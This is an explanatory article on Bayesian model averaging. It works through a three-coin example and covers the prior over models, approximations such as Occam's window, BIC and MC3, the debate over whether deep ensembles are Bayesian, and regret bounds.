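# Bayesian model averaging: committees of models, the prior over models, and what happens when every model is wrong

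## What is Bayesian model averaging?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a way of making predictions when several statistical models could account for the same data. The analyst calculates each model's probability given the data, then averages the models' predictions using those probabilities as weights. The usual alternative is model selection, in which the analyst picks the model that does best by some criterion and then proceeds as though it had produced the data. Economists use BMA to forecast growth and inflation, and researchers in ecology, meteorology, psychology and hydrology also use it. A committee is any set of models whose predictions are combined by a weighted average or a vote, and each model in it is a member.

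*A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (Hinne, Gronau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a passenger on a platform who wants to know how late the train will be. If a slow freight train is on the line (probability 0.60), the passenger's train could arrive at any moment. If there is a hailstorm (0.25), the wait will be about half an hour, and if there has been an accident (0.15), it will be several hours. A passenger who plans only for the freight train, because it is the most likely cause, has a 40 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one. The passenger cares only about the length of the delay, and a sensible forecast of it takes all the causes into account.

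A study's conclusion can depend heavily on which model the researcher chooses. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2017) describes work by Durlauf and colleagues on whether executions deter murder. They fitted 20 models, which differed in choices such as the form of the regression and the treatment of states with no murders. Estimates of the lives saved by each execution, net of the execution itself, ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. An analyst who reported only one model's estimate, with the usual margin of error, would have hidden nearly all of that spread.

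Hinne and colleagues trace the idea to passages in Jevons (1874) and Jeffreys (1939). *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) dates the first mention of model combination to 1963, the year of George Barnard's paper "New methods of quality control", and the basic scheme of BMA to 1978, when the economist Edward Leamer published *Specification Searches*. David Madigan and Adrian Raftery coined the name in the 1990s and, with two co-authors, wrote the standard tutorial, *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999). The method developed slowly partly because computing power was limited. *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging* (Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery, 2011) considers 41 possible determinants of economic growth, each of which a regression can include or leave out. That makes 2<sup>41</sup> models,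 about two trillion, and sums over that many models were out of reach before the computing advances of the 1990s.

### The averaging formula

A statistical model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible set of data. Most models contain unknown numbers called parameters. A model of a bent coin, for instance, has one parameter, the chance of heads. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data for given values of its parameters. If the chance of heads is 0.75, a given sequence of six heads and two tails has likelihood 0.75<sup>6</sup> × 0.25<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.011.

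BMA also needs two priors, which the analyst has to supply before seeing the data. The parameter prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of a single model's parameters. The model prior gives a probability to each model as a whole. Eicher and colleagues define this as the probability that a model is correct, given that one of the models under consideration is correct.

Write $y$ for the observed data, $M_k$ for the $k$-th of $K$ models and $\theta_k$ for its parameters. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, show that the two priors turn the separate models into one large model, which produces data in three stages. A draw from the model prior settles which model is in force. A draw from that model's parameter prior settles its parameters. The model then generates the data. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the three steps:

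$$p(y,\theta_k,M_k)=p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\;p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\;p(M_k).$$

Everything else follows from this product by adding up and dividing. Nobody observes the parameters, so the analyst sums over all their possible values (an integral, when they vary continuously). That gives the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the model as a whole:

$$p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\;p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\;d\theta_k.$$

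The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over the parameter prior, and it can be far below the likelihood's maximum. Suppose the bent-coin model has a flat parameter prior, so that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. For a given sequence of six heads and two tails, the likelihood peaks at 0.0111, but its average is 1/252, or about 0.0040. A model in which the coin is exactly fair gives the same sequence a probability of 1/256, or about 0.0039. The bent-coin model's freedom to fit the data therefore barely raises its marginal likelihood above the fair-coin model's. A narrower parameter prior around 0.75 would have raised the average, and in general the marginal likelihood is sensitive to the choice of parameter prior.

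Bayes' rule now gives each model's probability after the data, its posterior weight:

$$p(M_k\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(y\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}.$$

The denominator only makes the weights sum to one, and it cancels when we compare two models. Their posterior odds are the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, known as the Bayes factor, times the ratio of their prior probabilities.

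What remains is the forecast. A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model or a committee gives to the next observation, $\tilde y$. For a single model it comes from averaging over the parameter values that remain plausible after the data; the bent coin with its flat prior, after six heads in eight tosses, gives heads a probability of 7/10. For the committee, the three-stage story supplies the last step. Exactly one model is in force, so the event "the next observation is $\tilde y$" splits into $K$ separate cases whose probabilities add, and the product rule breaks each case into two factors:

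$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\tilde y,M_k\mid y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\tilde y\mid M_k,y)\;p(M_k\mid y).$$

This is the BMA formula. As Steel points out, it averages over parameter values inside each model and then over the models. If we assume that exactly one model on the list produced the data, the formula follows from the rules of probability alone.

### Three coins

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of three kinds of coin, that land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it eight times and gets six heads. What is the probability of heads on the ninth toss?

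Each kind of coin is a model with a prior probability of one third. None of the coins has an unknown parameter, so the marginal likelihood of each is its likelihood. For the first row of the table, this is 0.2<sup>6</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup>, and the other rows use the same calculation.

| Chance of heads | Model prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior weight | Weight × chance of heads |
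|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.000041 | 0.000014 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.003906 | 0.001302 | 0.271 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.010486 | 0.003495 | 0.727 | 0.581 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.004811 | 1 | 0.717 |

The committee predicts heads with probability 0.717. The likelihoods are for one particular order of heads and tails. Counting all 28 possible orders would multiply every likelihood by 28 and leave the weights unchanged. The Bayes factor of the 0.8 coin against the fair coin is 2.7, which is weak evidence, and the fair coin keeps more than a quarter of the weight. The Bayes factor of the 0.8 coin against the 0.2 coin is 256, and the 0.2 coin has almost no weight left.

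No coin in the box has a 0.717 chance of heads. Hinne and colleagues warn that an averaged estimate may represent none of the models behind it, and suggest that the problem then is summarizing a distribution with several peaks as one number. The spread is easy to report as well. The variance of an averaged quantity is the average variance within the models plus the variance between them. Each coin's chance of heads is known exactly, so all the variance here is between models, and the standard deviation around 0.717 is about 0.14. Someone who selected the 0.8 coin and ignored the others would report 0.8 with no uncertainty.

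### Marking a forecast

The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome probability 1 scores 0, and every other forecast scores less. If the ninth toss lands heads, the committee scores ln 0.717 = −0.33, the 0.8 coin on its own −0.22 and the fair coin −0.69. If it lands tails, the committee scores −1.26, the 0.8 coin −1.61 and the fair coin −0.69. The 0.8 coin therefore scores 0.11 more than the committee on heads and 0.35 less on tails.

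Log scores also explain the posterior weights. A coin's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the eight tosses, so the logarithm of the likelihood is the coin's total log score: −4.56 for the 0.8 coin, −5.55 for the fair coin and −10.10 for the 0.2 coin. The gap of 0.99 between the top two is the logarithm of their Bayes factor, 2.7. With an equal model prior, each model's posterior weight is proportional to the exponential of its total log score on the data so far. The same holds for models with unknown parameters, provided that the forecast of each observation uses only the observations before it.

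The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns the log score into a distance from the truth. It is the average log score lost per observation by predicting with a distribution $q$ when the true distribution is $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. If the coin on the table is the 0.8 coin, a forecaster who treats it as fair loses an average of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 per toss. With the committee's forecast of 0.717, the average loss is 0.018.

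### In what sense the average is best

Textbooks and papers often call BMA optimal for prediction, which is true in a limited sense. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain that BMA is optimal if the prior is correct, meaning that the test cases come from the joint prior over models and parameters. Suppose we repeatedly draw a model and its parameters from that prior, then draw data from the model. On average over these draws, no forecast that uses only the observed data has a higher log score than the BMA predictive distribution, and no such point forecast has a lower squared error than its mean.

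The proof for the log score is short. In the lottery, once the data $y$ are in, the next observation has the distribution $p(\tilde y\mid y)$ given by the averaging formula. Any other forecast $q$ therefore scores worse on average by exactly the KL divergence between $p(\tilde y\mid y)$ and $q$, which is never negative. Since $q$ can be any forecast, including one from a single member model, no forecast has a better expected log score than the average.

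The coin example shows where the advantage comes from. The next table gives the expected loss per toss, in KL divergence, for the committee and for a forecaster who picks the 0.8 coin because it has the largest weight.

| Coin actually drawn | Posterior weight | Committee's loss | Loss from selecting the 0.8 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.576 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.104 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.018 | 0 |
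| Weighted average | | 0.043 | 0.063 |

In nearly three cases out of four, selection does better because it has picked the right coin. It does worse overall because it falls further behind in the remaining cases. Over many rounds with the box, averaged across every possible number of heads in eight tosses, the committee beats a forecaster who always picks the most likely coin by a log score of about 0.012 per forecast. This small advantage shrinks towards zero for much longer runs of tosses, because the weights then concentrate on the coin being tossed.

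The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular coin or about coins from a different box. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. The committee's forecast is an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so it is always below 0.8, and the 0.8 coin alone predicts better than the committee after any data. Steel (2022), in *Bayesian Model Averaging and some applications*, likewise states that BMA predicts at least as well as any single model provided that the data come from the mixture that the priors describe.

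### Closed, complete and open settings

Whether that condition can hold depends on whether the true source of the data is on the list of models. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified problems by this distinction in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), and Yao and colleagues restate their definitions.

In the closed setting (called "M-closed" in the literature, where M is the list of models), the true source is one of the candidates, though nobody knows which. The box of coins is closed by construction.

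In the complete setting ("M-complete"), the true source is not among the candidates, but the analyst has a model of it that they believe. The analyst still uses the candidates because they are easier to compute with or explain. For example, a physicist might have a trustworthy simulation of a coin's flight that takes a day to run, and use the three simple coin models for everyday forecasts.

In the M-open setting, the true source of the data is not among the candidate models, and nobody can write it down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power, or because the problem is too hard. Examples would include a coin whose tosser changes grip over time, and most economies.

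Sources define "open" differently. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) separates complete from open problems by whether the analyst has formulated an acceptable model of his or her own beliefs, so the same data can pose a complete problem for one person and an open one for another. Steel (2017) uses "open" for every case in which the truth is missing from the list.

BMA belongs to the closed setting because its formula assumes that exactly one of the models is true. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the usual packages use a non-informative prior over the models by default, on the assumption that one of them is true. Outside the closed setting, the weights can still be computed and still sum to one, but with enough data they concentrate on the single model nearest the truth in KL divergence, even where a mixture of models would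 predict better. Steel (2017) notes that most theorems about BMA assume the closed setting and that the open one is more realistic for economics. He still recommends BMA, and interprets the model prior as a judgement about which models would be useful approximations of the true process.

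## When does a weighted committee reproduce the Bayesian average?

A committee that contains every candidate model, each with its posterior weight, reproduces the Bayesian average exactly, as in the three-coin forecast of 0.717. But a long list of models can take too long to compute. At one millisecond per model, a computer would need about 70 years to work through the two trillion growth regressions that Eicher and colleagues consider. Analysts therefore leave models out, approximate the weights or sample models at random.

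### Leaving out improbable models

The simplest shortcut is to drop models with almost no weight. *Bayesian model averaging: A systematic review and conceptual classification* (Fragoso and Louzada Neto, 2015) credits this method, called Occam's window, to Madigan and Raftery (1994). The analyst finds the model with the highest posterior probability, discards every model whose posterior probability is smaller by more than some factor, often 20, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. A stricter version also discards any model that has a simpler and more probable model nested inside it.

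In the coin example, the window drops only the 0.2 coin, because the 0.8 coin is 256 times as probable, and the forecast changes from 0.717 to 0.719. In general, if the dropped models have a total posterior probability of ε, no predicted probability can change by more than ε.

Dropping models with small weights is risky because many small weights can add up to a large share. Suppose the best model is 25 times as probable as each of 1,000 others. A window with a factor of 20 keeps only the best model, which holds 1/41 of the total, or 2.4 per cent. After rescaling, its weight is 1, and the loss can't be seen in the output.

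### Weights from the Bayesian information criterion

Even for a short list, the integral in the marginal likelihood can be hard to calculate. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids it. For a model with $d_k$ parameters, $n$ observations and a maximum likelihood of $\hat L_k$, it is

$$\mathrm{BIC}_k=d_k\ln n-2\ln\hat L_k,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_k/2}=\frac{\hat L_k}{n^{d_k/2}}.$$

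The analyst replaces the marginal likelihood with $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_k/2}$, multiplies it by the model prior and rescales. This approximation relies on the likelihood forming a narrow peak when there is plenty of data, with a width in each parameter that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the parameter prior, so it is roughly the peak's height times the share of the prior under the peak. Each parameter therefore reduces the marginal likelihood by a factor of about $\sqrt n$.

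For the bent coin's eight tosses, dividing the maximum likelihood of 0.0111 by $\sqrt 8$ gives 0.00393, very close to the exact marginal likelihood of 0.00397. The match is partly luck, because BIC ignores the parameter prior and the exact shape of the peak. For a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time, the BIC value settles at about four times the exact one under a flat prior as the number of tosses grows. This error matters less with more tosses, because the Bayes factor between a good model and a bad one usually grows far beyond four.

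BIC is safer as a filter than as a source of final weights, because a filter only has to get the important models onto a shortlist, in any order. Makieła (2026), in *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors*, filters this way for stochastic frontier models, regressions that economists use to measure how far firms fall short of best practice. He scores all the models by BIC, then calculates marginal likelihoods more carefully for the best 4,000. With 27 candidate variables, which make 134 million models, a shortlist of 20,000 added five seconds to the run. Makieła finds that this kind of exhaustive search is feasible for up to about 30 variables, so the growth regressions, with 41, are still too large for it.

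### Walking from model to model

For longer lists, the usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The version for regression models, known as MC<sup>3</sup>, repeats four steps:

1. Start from some model and propose a neighbour, by adding or removing one variable chosen at random.
2. Multiply each model's marginal likelihood by its prior probability, and divide the neighbour's result by the current model's.
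3. If the ratio is one or more, move to the neighbour. If it is less than one, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
4. Record the model where the walk now stands, even if it has not moved.

The sum over all models, which made the exact weights impractical to compute, cancels from the ratio. In the long run, the walk spends a share of its time at each model equal to that model's posterior weight. For example, a walk at the 0.8 coin accepts a proposed move to the fair coin with probability 0.37, while a walk at the fair coin always accepts a proposed move to the 0.8 coin. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent only if the walk spends 2.7 times as long at the 0.8 coin, which is the ratio of the two coins' posterior weights.

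The guarantee holds only for a very long walk. The analyst has to discard the early steps, which still depend on the starting point. Successive models also resemble each other, so 1,000 steps provide less information than 1,000 independent draws. A walk can get stuck among a few similar models and miss an equally good group elsewhere. Makieła adds that a computer cannot effectively split a single walk among many processors, because each step depends on the one before. He prefers exhaustive search where possible.

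At the end, the analyst can average the predictions over all the steps, so that a model visited 50 times counts 50 times, or list each visited model once and give it its posterior weight, rescaled over the list. A comment printed with the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues suggests that the list may be more efficient for linear models, where the weights are easy to calculate up to a constant. Either method approximates the Bayesian average, but combining them is a mistake.

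### Why random draws need equal votes

The right weights depend on how the members got onto the committee. If a search finds member $\theta$ with probability $q(\theta)$, then each time it turns up it should receive a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{q(\theta)}.$$

If every model is equally likely to be drawn, $q$ is constant and each member's weight should be proportional to its posterior probability. If the members are drawn from the posterior itself, the numerator and denominator are equal and every draw gets the same weight, because more probable models already have more influence by being drawn more often.

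If we draw 1,000 coins from the posterior after six heads in eight tosses, we should expect about 3 coins with a 0.2 probability of heads, 271 fair coins and 726 with a 0.8 probability. Averaging their forecasts with equal weights gives a 0.717 probability of heads on the next toss, which is the exact Bayesian average. If we also weight each drawn coin by its posterior probability, the fair coins get a total weight of 271 × 0.271 = 73 and the 0.8 coins get 726 × 0.727 = 528. The fair coins' share of the weight falls from 27 per cent to 12 per cent, and the forecast rises to 0.763.

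Weighting twice in this way squares the posterior probabilities, which, with the equal model prior used here, is equivalent to counting the same eight tosses twice. A larger committee doesn't help, because the forecast converges to 0.763 as the number of draws grows. If the box works as described, the error lowers the average log score by about 0.006 per toss.

Correctly weighted draws still leave a sampling error. The typical error in the average of $S$ independent draws is $0.136/\sqrt S$, where 0.136 is the standard deviation between the coins. The last column of the table gives the average log score lost compared with the exact committee.

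| Number of draws | Typical error in the forecast | Log score lost per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.0005 |

With only five draws, one committee in five consists entirely of 0.8 coins and forecasts 0.8, the same as if we had selected one model. Always selecting the 0.8 coin loses 0.020, so a committee of five random draws recovers a little over half of the gain from averaging. Listing the coins is clearly better when there are only three. Sampling is useful when the members can't all be listed, as with a model whose parameters can take any value in a continuous range.

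### Neural networks trained from different random starts

A neural network has a very large number of parameters, often millions. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to fit the data better. If each setting of the parameters is treated as a separate model, the Bayesian forecast is an average over all possible settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Nobody can calculate that average exactly for a large network.

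In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed a simpler committee, the deep ensemble. They trained the same network several times on the same data from different random starts, then averaged the predictions with equal weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that this is a way of carrying out Bayesian model averaging, although many researchers had described it as a rival to Bayesian methods.

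They argue that the calculation is meant to get the average prediction right, and that an accurate map of the posterior is only a means to that end. Two parameter settings that fit the data well but make the same predictions are redundant, so a small committee should spread its members over settings that predict differently. Training moves the parameters downhill on a surface that measures how badly the network fits. The surface has many valleys, or basins, and training runs from different starting points tend to end in different ones. Older approximations explore a single basin, where the predictions vary little, while a deep ensemble picks one good setting from each of several.

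As data accumulate, BMA's weights concentrate on a single parameter setting. Some other committees do well because a combination of models can represent something that no single member can. Wilson and Izmailov expect a deep ensemble to behave like BMA, because its members are all fits of the same network to the same data, and more data would draw them together.

They tested the idea on a small regression problem, where they could closely approximate the Bayesian forecast with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow way of sampling parameters. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this reference than a standard single-basin method did, and the gap shrank as they added networks. The single-basin method was far too confident in the regions between clusters of data, and extra samples barely helped it. The result supports the claim about basins, but only on a toy problem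 and against a weak competitor. Their improved method, MultiSWAG, also samples around each trained network. It beat plain ensembles on badly blurred images, which suggests that using one point per basin leaves out something useful.

The main objection to treating a deep ensemble as a Bayesian average is that its votes need not match the posterior probabilities. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) analysed an idealised form of training and proved that the chance of ending at a given minimum equals the share of random starts that flow down to it, whatever the posterior probability of its basin. Suppose one basin holds 90 per cent of the posterior probability but attracts 30 per cent of the starts, and a second basin has the rest. An ensemble will give them about 30 and 70 per cent of the votes, however many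 networks we train. To correct this, we would multiply each vote by its basin's posterior probability divided by its share of starts, which is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for the first basin and 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 for the second, but nobody knows these numbers for a real network.

A known remedy is to add random noise during training, so that the members move around within their basins and, given unlimited time, between them. Plain ensembles lack this noise, which D'Angelo and Fortuin's *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) describes as crucial for sampling from the true posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) instead modifies each member, using a theory of very wide networks, so that the committee approximates the Bayesian forecast.

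In practice, the corrections have brought little gain. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with two corrected versions on eight regression datasets. The plain version had the best average log score on three datasets, a version with noise on three, and a version with noise and a force pushing members apart on two. The researchers attribute these similar results to there being far more minima than members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members were alone in their basins, and which method had put them there made almost no difference. A committee that small cannot represent the proportions among basins, with or without the corrections, so the similar results are weak evidence about whether plain ensembles are Bayesian.

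### Recent comparisons

Many experiments compare an ensemble with its average member, but no ensemble can do worse in this comparison. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, points out that the loss of an averaged prediction is never worse than the average loss of the members. For example, if two equally weighted models give heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 and the toss lands heads, the committee's log score is ln 0.65 = −0.43, while its members' scores average −0.46. The inequality holds for any members, Bayesian or not.

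*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks trained on many artificial datasets to make predictions for new tables of data. Within the range of table sizes used in training, ensembles improved the log score by 1.7 to 3.1 per cent over their average member. On tables of 1,000 rows, switching to a single network of the next size up gave roughly the same improvement as ensembling.

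A better test compares ensembles with samples from the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report such tests, using samplers that start from trained networks and explore the region around them. On a small regression problem about aircraft wings, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single sampling run, and took longer to compute. The table shows two of their larger comparisons, both on image recognition.

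| Network | Parameters | Ensemble's log score | Sampler's log score | Accuracy, ensemble and sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | −0.30 | −0.26 | 0.90 and 0.91 |
| Vision Transformer | 22 million | −0.99 | −0.77 | 0.77 and 0.77 |

Sampling improved the probabilities much more than the accuracy. Sommer and Rügamer, who develop these samplers, concede that nobody can guarantee that the samples represent the whole posterior. Their samplers start from the networks that ordinary training produces, so a run that stays near its start explores only a basin the ensemble had already found. The results therefore mainly show the value of exploring each basin. Predicting with a sampled committee can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with one network.

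Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation of deep ensembles' success that doesn't treat the members as posterior draws. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted copies of the data, as in bagging, and separated the disagreement caused by the data from the disagreement caused by random starts and shuffling. In their experiments, random starts and shuffling caused more of the disagreement, and this is the part that deep ensembles capture. They also proved that the total disagreement matches the Bayesian measure of model uncertainty when there is plenty of data. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the data can single out one best setting of its parameters. The second assumption is doubtful for large networks because changes such as swapping two hidden units alter the parameters but not the predictions, as Kobialka, Kolb and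 colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*.

### The prior that an ensemble implies

If a deep ensemble is a Bayesian average, it must have a prior. Wilson and Izmailov start from a conventional one, a broad bell curve over each parameter. Training can include this prior as a penalty on large parameter values, and each trained network is then a local peak of the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes the ensemble as replacing the whole posterior with equal probabilities at such peaks. On this view, the committee is a rough approximation to the Bayesian average under a reasonable prior.

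Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) propose in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average with an unusual prior. In empirical Bayes, the analyst uses the data to choose the prior, usually to make the marginal likelihood as large as possible. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it cannot exceed the maximum likelihood, and it reaches that maximum only if the prior puts all its probability on best-fitting parameter settings. These settings all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. If every trained network reaches the maximum, an ensemble with equal votes is therefore the exact Bayesian average for a prior divided equally among its members.

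The bent coin shows how strong this prior is. After six heads in eight tosses, a single chance of heads, 0.75, fits best. The empirical prior puts all its probability on that value, so the forecast is 0.75 with no uncertainty about the coin, whereas the flat prior gave 0.70. Networks avoid this collapse onto a single setting only because many settings fit the data equally well. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors may be too strong, since updating them on the data by Bayes' rule leaves them unchanged, and that infinitely many of them have the same marginal likelihood.

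Matching the Bayesian average under some prior is also a weak reason to use a committee. Any committee with equal votes is an exact Bayesian average if each member's prior probability is inversely proportional to its likelihood. If we gave the three coins equal votes after six heads in eight tosses, the forecast would be 0.5, and the matching prior would give the 0.2 coin a probability of 0.986, which nobody who knew how the box was filled would assign.

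The disagreement is partly about whether the prior has to be fixed in advance. Wild and colleagues hold it fixed and conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense, while Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use the data to choose it. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that most researchers still do not accept deep ensembles as Bayesian.

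## How does the prior over models change the prediction?

The prior that would justify equal votes for the three coins is extreme, but much milder priors also move the forecast. The posterior odds of two models are their prior odds times the Bayes factor, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p(M_1\mid y)}{p(M_2\mid y)}=\ln\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}+\ln\frac{p(y\mid M_1)}{p(y\mid M_2)}.$$

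The last term is the difference between the two models' total log scores, and it changes with every observation. The term before it comes from the model prior and never changes, so the prior acts as a head start, measured in the same units as the log score. Prior odds of 8 to 1 give a head start of 2.08, however many observations there are.

Suppose the box holds one 0.2 coin, eight fair coins and one 0.8 coin, and the drawn coin again lands heads six times in eight tosses.

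| Chance of heads | Model prior | Likelihood | Posterior weight | Weight under the equal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.000041 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.003906 | 0.748 | 0.271 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.010486 | 0.251 | 0.727 |
| Forecast of heads | | | 0.575 | 0.717 |

The 0.8 coin starts 2.08 behind the fair coin in log probability and gains 0.99 from the tosses, so it ends 1.09 behind, at odds of about 1 to 3. With 60 heads in 80 tosses, it gains 9.87 and ends 7.79 ahead, at odds of about 2,400 to 1, and the forecast is 0.80 under either prior.

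The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a medical example with the same arithmetic. A blood test detects HIV in 99 per cent of infected people and wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of the others, so the Bayes factor of a positive result is 19.8. If one person in ten in the patient's risk group has HIV, a positive result raises the probability of infection to 0.69. If one in a thousand has it, the probability rises only to 0.02, and it would take three positive results to raise it to 0.89, assuming the test's errors are independent.

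### How long the head start lasts

Take two models without unknown parameters, which give the next observation the distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$, and suppose that the observations are independent draws from a true distribution $p$. On average, each observation changes the log odds in favour of the first model by

$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q_1(x)}{q_2(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(p,q_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p,q_1).$$

Neither model has to be true. If the first is nearer to the truth, and the prior odds against it are $O$ to 1, the data cancel its handicap after roughly

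$$n\approx\frac{\ln O}{\mathrm{KL}(p,q_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p,q_1)}$$

observations. With odds of 1,000 to 1 and a difference of 0.05 per observation, this is 6.91/0.05, or about 138 observations. Odds of a million to one only double the time.

With prior odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the fair coin and an average log-likelihood difference of 0.193 per toss in favour of the 0.8 coin, the data offset the prior after about 11 tosses on average. Individual runs vary a lot. After 11 tosses, the 0.8 coin is more probable than the fair coin only if at least nine were heads, which happens 62 per cent of the time when the 0.8 coin is the one being tossed.

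A prior's influence lasts longest when the models are hard to tell apart. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.51, predicting with a fair coin loses only 0.0002 per toss in expected log score, and prior odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the fair coin last for about 10,400 tosses. The total expected loss over that period is about 2.08 in both examples, because the number of tosses is the log of the prior odds divided by the loss per toss.

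The formula assumes that the difference stays constant, which fails when a model has parameters to learn. Suppose a coin is fair, and compare the fair-coin model with the bent-coin model, which has a flat prior on its parameter. The bent-coin model's predictions soon become almost as good, so the Bayes factor in favour of the fair coin grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bent coin, it takes about 1.6 million tosses to cancel them, even if exactly half of the tosses land heads.

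Steel warns economists that the weights remain sensitive to prior assumptions even as the sample grows. The prior over models contributes a fixed amount to the log odds between two models, whatever the sample size, so it stops mattering only if the contribution from the evidence becomes much larger.

### A guarantee that holds whatever the truth

BMA also has a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the data come from. Define the log loss as the log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. If the committee forecasts each observation from the ones before it, the probabilities it gives to the outcomes multiply to

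$$p(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(M_j)\,p(y\mid M_j).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, $p(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k)$. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

$$-\ln p(y)\;\le\;-\ln p(y\mid M_k)+\ln\frac{1}{p(M_k)}.$$

The committee's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any member by at most the logarithm of one over that member's prior probability. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves this and calls it a constant regret because the bound does not grow with the amount of data. The proof works for any sequence of observations, including one that an opponent has chosen to make the committee predict badly.

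By Bayes' rule, the committee's total log score trails a member's by exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the member's posterior weight to its prior weight. After six heads in eight tosses, the committee with the equal prior trails the 0.8 coin by ln(0.727/0.333) = 0.78, and the limit is ln 3 = 1.10. With a prior of 0.1 on the 0.8 coin, the committee trails it by 0.92, and the limit is 2.30. After 60 heads in 80 tosses, both committees have almost reached their limits, and the one with the 0.1 prior trails the other by 1.20 in total, or 0.015 per toss.

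With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, and halving the probability given to what happened adds one bit. With 1,024 equally likely models, the committee's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that of the best model. Over 10,000 observations, that is 0.001 bits each. The guarantee is much weaker for short datasets and long lists of models. With the two trillion growth regressions and an equal prior, the limit is 41 bits. Spread over 100 observations, that means the committee could give each outcome a probability about a quarter lower than the best regression does.

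Computer scientists study the same problem under the name "prediction with expert advice". *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) describes it as a game in which a player blends the experts' forecasts and tries to keep its total loss close to the best expert's. In *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017), the player weights each expert by its prior times $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. With log loss and $\eta=1$, $e^{-L}$ is the likelihood, so these weights are BMA's posterior weights.

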